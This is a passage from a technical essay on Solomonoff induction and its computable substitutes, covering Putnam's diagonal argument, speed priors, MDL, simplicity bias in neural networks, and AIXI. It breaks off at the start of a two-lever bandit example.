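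Sterkenburg objects that arguments for a particular universal machine look like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid. He would rather people state what their method assumes and ask where that assumption is appropriate.

The objection still partly applies to the proposal of Ebtekar and colleagues. They acknowledge that one can build a finite q into the machine, which makes their method ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal machine. They still need a common machine U to measure the constants, and they recommend one that everybody can agree on and that keeps those constants small. An agent that used the rigged machine V as its U could satisfy Theorem 3 and still forecast a 0 after ten 1s, because the constant would allow for the mistake.

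They use the choice of language to support a different claim, that although M^q may predict badly, no predictor the learner could realistically have built would then have done much better in log loss. This claim relies on the learner's information limiting which other predictors it could have used, not on the world being simple in the learner's language. They also prove a more familiar kind of bound, in which the expected excess loss depends on the complexity of the source relative to q, but they consider it weak because nothing about the learner's information stops the world from being complicated.

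This is a good reason to build in everything one knows, and it requires no belief about how simple the world is. Doing so makes the prior objective only in the sense that learners with the same information and the same U get the same forecasts. Sterkenburg's point still applies to any remaining choice between languages that are equally easy to reach. Suppose a learner has both the original and the exchanged language on its tape and gives each a weight of one half. "All 1s" and "ten 1s, then 0s" then have equal weights, and after ten 1s the learner's forecast for the next bit is exactly 1/2. It will lose at most one bit more than if it had used only the better language, but it has no basis for saying which language is better.

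## Replacing the uncomputable prior with one that can be run

No program can calculate the universal prior's forecasts, even once a reference machine has been chosen. In 1963 Hilary Putnam, criticising Carnap's inductive logic, proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. He argued that a universal method of induction should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements.

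### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Putnam's own proof was rather involved, but Sterkenburg gives a short version. Take any predictor that a program can run. An adversary writes another program, which builds a sequence one bit at a time:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far to get its probability for a 1.
2. If that probability is below 1/2, print a 1. Otherwise, print a 0.
3. Go back to step 1 with the longer string.

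The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its total log loss on the first n bits is at least n. The sequence is computable, since the adversary's program prints it, and a forecaster that ran the same program would have no loss. The predictor's regret against that forecaster therefore grows without limit.

Here are the first steps for Laplace's rule:

| Bits so far | Forecast of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
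|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The adversary defeats Laplace's rule with the sequence 010101…, on which the rule does slightly worse than guessing. Against the uniform prior, which always gives each bit probability 1/2, the adversary outputs only 0s.

Adding the missing pattern, 0101…, lets the agent learn it but leaves another sequence that the agent cannot learn. Suppose a new agent gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 0. It initially assigns probability 1/4 to a 1, so the adversary prints a 1. That refutes the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The adversary then continues with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the new agent cannot learn the resulting sequence, 100101….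 Adding that sequence as well would create yet another one that the agent cannot learn.

A program can calculate some predictors' probabilities only to within a small error, so it may be unable to tell whether a forecast is exactly 1/2. The adversary can still pick a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 0.51, so the predictor loses at least 0.97 bits on every prediction.

### What a program can approximate

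The same argument shows that no program can calculate the universal prior M. If one could, the adversary's sequence against M would be computable, and M would give the sequence's first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. This contradicts the fact that M dominates every computable hypothesis, which keeps the probability it gives to the first n bits of any computable sequence above some fixed positive number, however large n is.

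Putnam's argument does not work against M because the adversary cannot carry out step 1. A program can approximate M(x) only from below, by adding weight whenever it finds another program that prints x, so the adversary may never establish which bit is less likely under M.

Forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself. A forecast is the ratio M(x1) / M(x), and the estimates of both parts can rise as the search continues, so their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the toy machine that feeds coin flips to three simple rules runs very slowly on the input 1000, which makes it print 1s forever. After ten 1s, a search might first find only the inputs that copy random bits. These contribute 8 units of weight to ten 1s and 4 units to eleven 1s, so the estimated forecast of a 1 is 0.5. The search then finds the input that prints ten 1s followed by 0s, and the forecast falls to 4/9, or 0.44. Finally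 it finds the input 1000, and the forecast rises to 0.995. The estimate of M for ten 1s rises throughout, from 8 to 9 to 1,033 units.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no better method exists. Sterkenburg's proof is simpler. Suppose a program could approximate M's forecasts from below. The adversary could print 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 rose above 1/2, then print a 0 and start again. The estimate would always rise above 1/2 eventually, because "only 1s from now on" is a computable continuation of any past, and M learns every computable sequence. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which M gave a probability below 1/2. This is a contradiction, because M must learn that sequence too. The proof needs estimates that never fall, because if an estimate above 1/2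 could drop back later, the adversary would have no reliable signal for when to print the 0.

| Quantity | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of Laplace's rule | Calculate them exactly |
| M(x) | Produce estimates that rise towards M(x), with an unknown error |
| M's forecasts, normalised or not | Produce estimates that converge but may rise or fall on the way, with an unknown error |
| M without the programs that fall silent | On some reference machines, not even produce estimates that converge |

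Leike and Hutter compare estimating M's forecasts to running an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They think a theoretical ideal should at least allow this kind of approximation, since an ordinary computer can't handle anything harder to compute.

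Someone who must issue a forecast today has to stop the search and use the current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can decide when to stop, the search and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the forecaster has no usable method.

### Limits on length and running time

The simplest substitute is to search only programs up to a fixed length and stop each one after a fixed number of steps. There are about 2.1 billion programs of up to 30 bits. A computer that carries out a billion steps per second could run them all for a million steps each in about 25 days. Doubling the maximum length to 60 bits would raise that to about 70 million years.

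Raising both limits brings the result closer to M, but at any fixed setting the agent ignores every pattern that needs a longer or slower program. The time limit also has to grow with the data, because a program needs at least a million steps to print a million bits.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a more efficient version that Vladimir Vovk found in 1989. The designer fixes in advance how many bits of a source's program the computer may read by the nth observation and how long the calculation may take. The first limit must grow only logarithmically with n, and the second must be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Vovk proved that a single predictor can then learn every source within those limits and still run in polynomial time. But a designer who chose a limit of n² steps would have no guarantee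 for a source that needs n³ steps.

### Speed priors

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed penalising slow programs instead of excluding them. Filan and colleagues study his speed prior along with a variant of their own, which has a simpler formula:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x), summed over the minimal programs p for x

Here time(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps therefore has the same weight as a 50-bit program that takes 2¹⁰. Schmidhuber's original prior counts length twice, so it gives the 20-bit program 2³⁰ times the weight of the 50-bit one.

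The variant gives a total probability of at most 1/t to all strings that no program can print within t steps. An agent using it therefore starts out at least 99.9999% confident that some program can print its data within a million steps.

The bet adds very little loss if the source is fast. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. The variant gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−1,000) / n², so its total log loss is at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n bits. This limit is about 1,040 bits after a million observations and 1,080 after a trillion, compared with 1,000 under the universal prior on the same machine. For a program that needs 2ⁿ steps, however, the limit is 1,000 + n bits, which is more than the n bits lost by guessing at random.

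For random sources, Filan and colleagues compare the variant with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If a program can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time, the variant's expected extra loss over n observations is at most of order √(n log n), so the average extra loss per observation approaches zero. Their method gives no useful bound of this kind for Schmidhuber's prior, and they suspect that none holds. A program that reproduces random data must include the coin flips, and Schmidhuber's prior counts program length twice, so each flip adds two bits to the penalty.

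| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence printed in polynomial time | Grow at most logarithmically | Grow at most logarithmically |
| Random sources estimable in polynomial time | No useful bound proved | Average disadvantage tends to zero |
| Time to calculate, in general | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to calculate on a sequence printed in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

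Neither running time is practical in general. Filan and colleagues calculate the priors in phases, each of which takes about twice as long as the one before and covers longer and slower programs. For Schmidhuber's prior, the weight not yet covered halves with every phase, so a string of 20 bits needs roughly 40 phases, or about 86 trillion steps. For the variant, their bound on that weight falls only in inverse proportion to the number of phases, so the same string could need about two million phases.

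Putnam's argument rules out a polynomial-time method for either prior. If a program could compute the variant in polynomial time, the adversary could also print its sequence in polynomial time. The variant would then have to make only logarithmically many errors on that sequence, but the adversary makes every prediction wrong. Any prior that learns every sequence computable within a given limit must therefore require more computation than that limit allows.

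### Choosing one short description

All these methods mix many programs. A cheaper approach is to pick a single hypothesis and use its forecasts. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, picks the hypothesis ν with the lowest total of

K(ν) − log₂ ν(x)

This is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the number needed to describe the data with its help.

The agent with three hypotheses about its stream of bits has codes of 1 bit for the fair coin, 4 bits for "all 1s" and 14 bits for "ten 1s, then 0s". After four 1s, the combined code lengths of hypothesis and data are 5, 4 and 14 bits, so an MDL agent uses "all 1s" and predicts another 1 with certainty. The mixture gives another 1 a probability of 0.83. If the first ten bits are 1s and the eleventh is a 0, the MDL agent's log loss on the eleventh bit is infinite, while the mixture's is 7.7 bits.

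MDL can still learn. In 2005 Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter proved that if the true source is among the hypotheses and has weight w, the expected total squared error is at most 21/w. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, that is about 21,500. The mixture's bound on the same error is the natural logarithm of 1/w, or about 7 for that weight. For a source of complexity 1,000 bits, the MDL bound is far too large to be useful.

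No program can reliably find the shortest total description over all computable hypotheses. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examine what happens if the search finds only a nearly shortest one. They also multiply K(ν) by a factor λ, which penalizes complicated hypotheses more when it is above 1 and less when it is below 1.

If the chosen description always scores within C bits of the best, and λ is at least 1, the expected total squared error is at most

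336 × λ × 2^(C/λ) / w

This is finite, so the forecasts still converge. A larger λ can make up for a poor search. With C = 10, the factor λ × 2^(C/λ) is 1,024 when λ is 1, but only 20 when λ is 10. Li and colleagues also show that the dependence on 1/w is unavoidable in the worst case, so MDL's much weaker guarantee is a real consequence of choosing one hypothesis.

If λ is below 1, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a fair coin has produced 1,000 bits and λ is 1/2. Describing the data as coin flips gives a score of about 1,000 bits. A program that contains the whole string and then prints 0s scores only about 500, because the length of a hypothesis now counts half. Li and colleagues prove that such memorising programs always score within a fixed number of bits of the lowest possible score, so a search that accepts any hypothesis within that margin may choose one every time. It would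 then predict each next bit with certainty but be wrong about half the time.

The guarantee also fails for every λ if the slack is a percentage. If the search only has to get within 1% of the best score, it can be about 10,000 bits off on a million fair coin flips. The hypothesis that the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.55 scores only about 7,250 bits worse than the true hypothesis, so the search may return it. The slack grows in proportion to the data, so the search may keep returning this false hypothesis forever.

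The positive result implies that a program always within C bits of the best description, over all computable hypotheses, would be a computable predictor that learned every computable source. Putnam's argument shows that no such predictor exists, so no program can stay within any fixed C on all data. The guarantee is useful only for a narrower set of hypotheses that a program can search well enough, and the true source has to be in that set.

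### Neth's dilemma

The two main problems with the universal prior are that it depends on the reference machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually reply to the first that forecasts from different machines converge when the data come from a computable source, and to the second that one can approximate the prior. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot give both replies at once, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

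Putnam's construction explains why. Every computable prior gives probability zero to the sequence that its adversary prints, but another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability. Laplace's rule and the agent that adds the alternating hypothesis to it are such a pair. After ten alternating bits, Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of 1/2, while the other agent gives it 0.9998. More data widens the disagreement, because the other agent becomes certain that the alternation will last forever, while Laplace's rule always gives that a probability of zero.

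Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that this problem is general. If one prior gives positive probability to an event to which another gives zero probability, the first must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement. The agent with the alternating hypothesis gives this outcome a probability of at least 1/2 before seeing any data.

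Two approximations can differ because they start from different machines or because they truncate the same prior differently. So even if everyone agreed on a machine, the choice of approximation could still make a lasting difference.

One could accept only approximations that agree about what is possible. Speed priors nearly meet this condition. The results of Filan and colleagues hold for any reference machine that can imitate others without slowing them down too much, so speed priors built on two such machines both predict well whenever the source is fast. Neth objects that all such proposals rule out some computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was meant to avoid doing that. He is right, but the assumption that the source is fast is at least explicit, and people can argue about whether it suits their data.

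Neth also considers the reply that an agent's real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. He grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such a prior. But he argues that any physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, and that it is unclear what would make it true that the agent had adopted an uncomputable one.

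### A gold standard for prediction

Solomonoff knew that nobody could run his method, but in 1997 he wrote that algorithmic probability could still be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Philosophers defend other ideals of rationality in the same way. Nobody has perfectly consistent beliefs, but people can be more or less consistent, and they can use the ideal to judge which changes to their beliefs are improvements.

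Sterkenburg doubts that the universal prior can do this. He points out that for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that imitates only that predictor within some finite limit on computation. The predictor then counts as an approximation to the universal prior on that machine. So we learn nothing about a method from the claim that it approximates Solomonoff induction unless we have already chosen a machine.

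He also thinks the ideal is a poor guide, because it does not show which approximations will do better on a limited amount of data. A computable approximation also lacks the ideal's guarantee of learning every computable source, however much computing power it has. In his view, the ideal then offers little guidance beyond including as many hypotheses as possible.

Sterkenburg is right that being close to the ideal guarantees nothing by itself. The useful guarantees for speed priors and MDL come from separate proofs about those methods, each with its own assumptions. But once someone has fixed a machine, the universal prior can help show that a predictor has missed a pattern. Suppose a predictor has lost 5,000 bits on some data, and a search finds a 3,000-bit program that prints the same data. The universal prior would have lost at least 2,000 bits less, and the program contains the pattern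 the predictor missed. Failing to find such a program proves little, because no general method can rule out that one exists.

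## Testing whether neural networks favour simple functions

A neural network has a prior even though nobody writes one down for it. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and an offset, applies a fixed function called the activation function, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match the examples.

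A neural network's parameters determine the function it computes, so one can measure its prior over functions before training by drawing the parameters at random many times and recording which function each draw produces. A function's prior probability is the share of draws that produce it. Solomonoff's construction assigns probabilities in the same way, using random programs on a universal machine instead of random parameters.

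A single unit with two binary inputs is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, and that w₁, w₂ and b are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Sixteen functions turn two bits into one, so a uniform prior would give each of them 6.25%. The unit's own prior is very different:

| Function | How many there are | Probability of each |
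|---|---|---|
| Same output for every input | 2 | 27.7% |
| Copies or reverses one of the two inputs | 4 | 4.8% |
| One input pair gets a different output from the other three | 8 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Depends on whether the two inputs are equal | 2 | 0 |

The two constant functions take up more than half the total because so many parameter settings produce them. If all three are positive, for example, the output is always 1. The last row shows that such a prior need not follow program length, since a program that checks whether two bits are equal is very short, but no single unit can compute this function.

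### The prior of a ten-layer network

Ebtekar and colleagues call it misleading to explain the success of large networks, as people often do, by their ability to represent almost any function, because histograms can approximate arbitrary functions too. A network that could represent every function but had a uniform prior would learn nothing, for the same counting reasons as any other learner. A network that generalises must therefore have a prior that is far from uniform and suits the data.

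In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so 128 output bits describe it completely. There are therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent all of them.

The researchers sampled the network's parameters 100 million times. Under a uniform prior over functions, the chance of any function appearing twice in that many samples is less than one in 10²². The network's prior instead made some functions far more probable than others, and the probable ones were simple.

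Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Mingard and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by referring back to patterns that have already occurred in it. Earlier work had found that a function's probability falls exponentially as this measure K(f) rises, with an upper limit of roughly

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. According to Mingard and colleagues, other measures of complexity give similar results.

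In earlier work, nobody could change the preference for simple functions by much, so good performance might have come from some other property of the networks. Mingard and colleagues got around this by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Drawing a tanh network's weights from a wider bell curve pushes it into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the preference for simple functions weakens. They compared a network whose weights had a standard deviation of 1 with one whose weights had a standard deviation of 8.

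Mingard and colleagues then trained each network on a target function, using 64 of the 128 inputs, until it got all 64 right. They tested it on the other 64 and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points.

On simple targets, the network with the stronger preference for simple functions made far fewer errors on the test inputs than the other network. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the examples did no better than chance on any target. The function that the network with the stronger preference found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the other network usually found functions that were more complex than the target.

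Both networks fitted their training examples perfectly, so difficulty in training does not explain why the second failed. Widening the weights could still have changed something besides the prior, so the comparison alone does not prove that simplicity caused the difference.

### How strong the preference has to be

The network that did badly also strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But the average is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of these functions would still appear about once in 30 trillion draws.

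Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each function, all levels of complexity have about the same total probability. If the probability of each function falls slightly more slowly, by a factor of 2^0.9 per bit, the total grows by a factor of 2^0.1 per bit. A level 100 bits higher would then be 1,024 times as probable, and the network would nearly always end up with a complex function.

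The first network's prior was nearly flat across levels of complexity, as in the case where the two effects cancel. The second network's prior put most of its probability on complex functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity is not enough unless it is about as steep as 2^(−K). They could not make the preference much steeper, and they note that a learner with too steep a preference would have difficulty finding complex functions when they are needed.

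Another experiment trained the networks on 100 inputs and discarded every function above a set complexity limit. All the learners did best when the limit matched the target's complexity. Raising it further made the uniform learner steadily worse, because more wrong functions became available to it. The first network was little affected because it rarely produced complex functions. The limit creates a small hypothesis class of the kind recommended in statistical learning theory, and the network's prior had much the same effect without a limit.

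### Predicting what training will find

If the prior explains generalisation, it should predict which functions a trained network ends up computing. Here, a learner that follows Bayes' rule keeps the weight of each function that fits all the examples and discards the rest. Instead of applying Bayes' rule, real networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a few examples. But some members of the same group had compared the two methods in 2021 and found that, to a first approximation, they give functions the same probabilities.

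Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find in three steps:

1. For each level of complexity, they took the probability that an untrained network computes a function at that level.
2. They found the functions at that level that were closest to the target, and calculated the chance that each would fit m random examples. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, this chance is (1 − ε)ᵐ. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries.
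3. They multiplied the two numbers and rescaled the results to add up to one.

The predictions captured the main trends for both networks, across three targets and several sizes of training set. This is better evidence than the comparison of error rates, because a hidden side effect of wider weights would have to produce the predicted distribution as well as raise the number of errors. The calculation requires knowing the target, so it explains what happened but could not replace training.

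Mingard and colleagues also tested networks on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Networks with wider weights and more layers again generalised worse, and on MNIST wider weights also shifted the prior towards complex functions. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, the network with the stronger preference for simple functions had a smaller advantage, as one would expect if the preference helps only when the data are simple. The image functions are too large for the calculation used in the seven-bit experiment, so the argument here relies on the similarity between the two sets of results.

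Mingard and colleagues address why neural networks generalise at all, but leave open why some generalise better than others. They think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from preferences that training itself introduces.

### Training on the output of random programs

Another approach uses training data to give a network the desired prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on universal Turing machines and trained networks to predict the output. They describe this as an attempt to build Solomonoff induction into a network, so that it does not have to search through programs for each forecast.

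A toy machine that feeds coin flips to three simple rules shows why this could work. In 16,384 runs, about 1,033 outputs begin with ten 1s, and about 1,028 of those continue with another 1. After seeing ten 1s, a network predicting these outputs minimises its average log loss by giving another 1 a probability of 1,028/1,033, or about 0.995. Conditioning the mixture on ten 1s gives the same probability. So a network that minimised its log loss on the output of random programs would reproduce the forecasts of the corresponding prior, without anyone calculating that prior. In practice, the programs need a time limit, and the network will only come near the minimum loss.

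Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from this kind of data. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* that the networks' skill carried over to algorithmic processes that were not in the training.

Cowsik and colleagues asked whether it would carry over to natural data, and whether random programs are the best ones to train on. They used two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A generator writes programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and a learner predicts the bytes that the programs print. Both start from random parameters, and neither trains on natural data.

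The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but adding random bytes can make any program's output arbitrarily hard to predict. They settled on a reward that compares the direction in which a program's output would move the learner's parameters with the direction in which those parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. The reward is small for programs the learner already predicts well, because their output would barely change the parameters, and for random bytes, because they would move the parameters in unrelated directions. A penalty also keeps the generator close to a prior that, like Solomonoff's, divides a program's probability by the same number for every extra instruction.

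For comparison, they trained learners on programs from that fixed prior, without a generator, and on text from random grammars, which imitate the nested structure of language. They tested all the learners on natural data and on six tasks, such as reversing a string or finding the larger of two numbers, that the learner had to work out from examples in its input.

| Test | Programs from the generator | Programs from the fixed prior | Random grammars |
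|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | Improves steadily with computation | Improves much more slowly | Better than the generator's programs |
| Images, music, audio and speech | Improves steadily with computation | Improves much more slowly | Much worse than the generator's programs |
| Six tasks learned from examples | Improves on all six, close to 100% on three | Little sign of learning | Good at one, weak on the rest |

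On the addition task, the learner first guesses common bytes, then copies bytes from the input. After about four examples it gets the lower four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight it gets the upper four right too.

The fixed prior's poor result matters most for judging the universal prior, because it is the closest of the three to Solomonoff's. It gives most useful programs so little probability that a learner rarely encounters them. The generator had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512 of training. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs from the fixed prior without finding one, and they estimate that finding one would take more than 53,000 rounds on average. Weights this small appear only as a constant in the error bounds, but in this experiment they determined whether a learner with a limited budget learned anything useful.

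Cowsik and colleagues explain the transfer by dividing what a predictor needs into two parts. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world, such as the spelling of English words. Universal structure, such as copying and nesting, occurs in many kinds of data. They propose that the loss on natural data follows

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the network, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it, D_u is the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Training on programs can increase only D_u. Since the loss still fell with computation, at rates comparable to those for training on natural data, they cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of ordinary training too. The formula fits their results, but it assumes that the two parts are separate and does not test whether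 they are.

The experiments only used networks with fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues also chose the training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA, so some information about natural data reached the learner indirectly.

Ebtekar and colleagues caution that training on program output determines a network's forecasts only for the sequences it trains on. Many functions would fit those sequences equally well but behave arbitrarily on other data, such as photographs. If the network still predicts photographs well, its design or training method must already have favoured functions that generalise. The synthetic data therefore cannot fully explain the network's success, and Ebtekar and colleagues recommend measuring which functions networks favour before any training.

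### Whether the shared preference is for low complexity in general

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, think that neural networks generally favour low complexity and that real data generally have it. Nearly all the problems that no-free-lunch theorems average over have close to the maximum complexity. Goldblum and colleagues argue that such problems are extremely rare in practice, that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks suit that structure. The theorems may therefore do little to limit practical machine learning.

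Several of the results above support part of this view. The preference for simple functions helped on simple targets and correctly labelled images, but helped less as targets became more complex. Training on programs improved predictions for photographs and speech. In both cases, real data had some property that networks favour.

The results do not show that the match is with Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues call the link to Solomonoff induction an interesting direction to explore. In the preprint of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they wrote that more research was needed to determine whether the connections were "superficial or profound".

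Sterkenburg expects the similarities between a neural network's prior and the universal prior to be superficial. He accepts that it is interesting, and possibly significant, that the network's prior resembles one that suits real data and corresponds to a popular compression method, Lempel–Ziv. But Lempel–Ziv is one computable code among many, and no computable prior has the dominance that makes the universal prior reliable. In his view, calling the network's prior a stand-in for the universal one therefore adds nothing to the finding that the network favours strings Lempel–Ziv compresses well. This preference is a particular assumption about the data, and he thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data it suits.

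Ebtekar and colleagues raise a related question about which language Goldblum and colleagues use to measure low complexity, and why they chose it. Pointing to the success of networks so far doesn't settle this, because past experience cannot justify a prior by itself. Still, Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful than Sterkenburg that modern networks roughly approximate universal induction.

Sterkenburg is right about the evidence from seven-bit functions. Each function is a string of only 128 bits, and the program that translates between two universal machines may be longer than that, so a function can be simple on one machine and complex on another. "Low Kolmogorov complexity" then has no definite meaning until someone picks a machine, whereas "low Lempel–Ziv complexity" does. The network's ability to represent every function doesn't help either, because on a finite set any prior that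 gives every function a nonzero probability, including the uniform prior, dominates every other prior.

The dispute affects what to expect from networks on new kinds of data. If networks favour short programs in general, they should cope with regularities that no common compression method detects. But if they favour only the regularities that Lempel–Ziv and similar methods detect, their success so far is little evidence that they can cope with others.

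### A measurement that would separate the two readings

The two readings make different predictions about functions that have short programs but that Lempel–Ziv compresses badly. The digits of π are a standard example, since they contain few repeated patterns for a compressor to use.

Such a test needs larger functions than the 128-output ones Mingard and colleagues used, because a program for π may take more than 128 bits. With 20 input bits, a function has 1,048,576 outputs, so a program of a few hundred bits is much shorter than the list of outputs. But counting random draws no longer works at this size. With a hundred million draws, we can detect only functions with a probability above about 2⁻²⁷, and a function with a 300-bit program might have a probability near 2⁻³⁰⁰.

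One can measure the preference indirectly, through log loss:

1. Choose many functions that have short, fast programs but score as complex under Lempel–Ziv. One of the middle bits of the product of two ten-bit numbers might be a candidate.
2. Match each one with a control function that has the same Lempel–Ziv score and no known short program.
3. Start with an untrained network. Show it the inputs one at a time, record its forecast for each output, and then train it on the correct answer.
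4. Compare the total log loss on each function with the total on its control.

A learner that favoured only functions whose outputs Lempel–Ziv can compress would lose about as much on both kinds of function, close to one bit per output. A learner that favoured short programs in general would lose much less on the functions that have short programs. If a function had a 300-bit program, the universal prior would lose only about 300 bits on the entire function, plus a constant that depends on the reference machine. Networks could fall anywhere between these two learners, and the difference between their losses on the two kinds of function would show how far their preference extends beyond what Lempel–Ziv detects.

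The programs must be fast as well as short. A good cipher also has a short program, but no practical learner can predict its output, so a network's failure to predict it would reflect a limit on computation rather than test the prior. The test also needs many unrelated kinds of function, since a network's design might happen to suit one kind.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and others that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter settings produce functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Narrow networks can encode small logic circuits, so random parameters favour functions with small circuits. But circuits have no loops, and many short programs depend on loops. Transformers that write out intermediate steps come closer to running general programs, but it is not yet known whether their parameters favour all short programs.

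Even a network that succeeded on every function in the test would not have a universal prior, because Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor.

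## Using the prior to choose actions

An agent that acts has to forecast what each possible action would lead to. Its choices also affect which data it learns from, whereas a predictor's forecasts have no effect on its data. Hutter applied the universal prior to this problem in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which introduced the agent AIXI.

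### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, made up of an observation and a numerical reward r. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the next action for every possible history, and an environment gives the probability of each percept after every history and action. Leike (2016) uses a robot as an example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Its actions move its motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its rewards might come from a human supervisor.

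An endless series of rewards can add up to infinity, so the agent gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much, and a reward two steps later 0.81 times as much. All rewards after the next 44 steps together have less than 1% of the total weight. In his 2000 paper, Hutter considered how far ahead the agent looks to be the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

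AIXI's beliefs are a universal mixture of environments:

ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts ‖ actions), summed over all environments ν in the class

This is the mixture from sequence prediction, except that each program also receives the agent's actions as input. The double bar separates the percepts, which the mixture predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.

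The value of a history h is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can achieve from there on, according to ξ:

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × r + γ × V(hae)], summed over all percepts e

AIXI takes the action a that attains this maximum. From the inside outwards, the terms are:

- r is the reward contained in the percept e. The factor 1 − γ is the next step's share of the total weight, or 0.1 if γ is 0.9.
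- V(hae) is the value of the longer history that results from action a and percept e. It gets the remaining share, γ.
- ξ(e | h, a) is the predictive probability of e after action a.
- The sum averages over all the percepts that might follow.
- The maximum picks the action with the highest average.

Since V appears on both sides, the formula expands into an endless alternation of maxima and averages. Each later maximum comes after the percepts the agent would have received by then, so the calculation accounts for what the agent would learn. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore be the best one if it brings useful information.

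In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter note that a best policy exists if there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. If two actions tie, AIXI may take either. Leike shows that AIXI is even harder to compute than the universal prior's forecasts, because no program can produce estimates that converge to its policy. But for any chosen margin, a program can produce estimates that converge to a policy whose value is within that margin of AIXI's.

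### A machine with two levers

An agent faces a machine with two levers, A and B, and each pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent has pulled A ten times and received 1 every time, but it has never pulled B.

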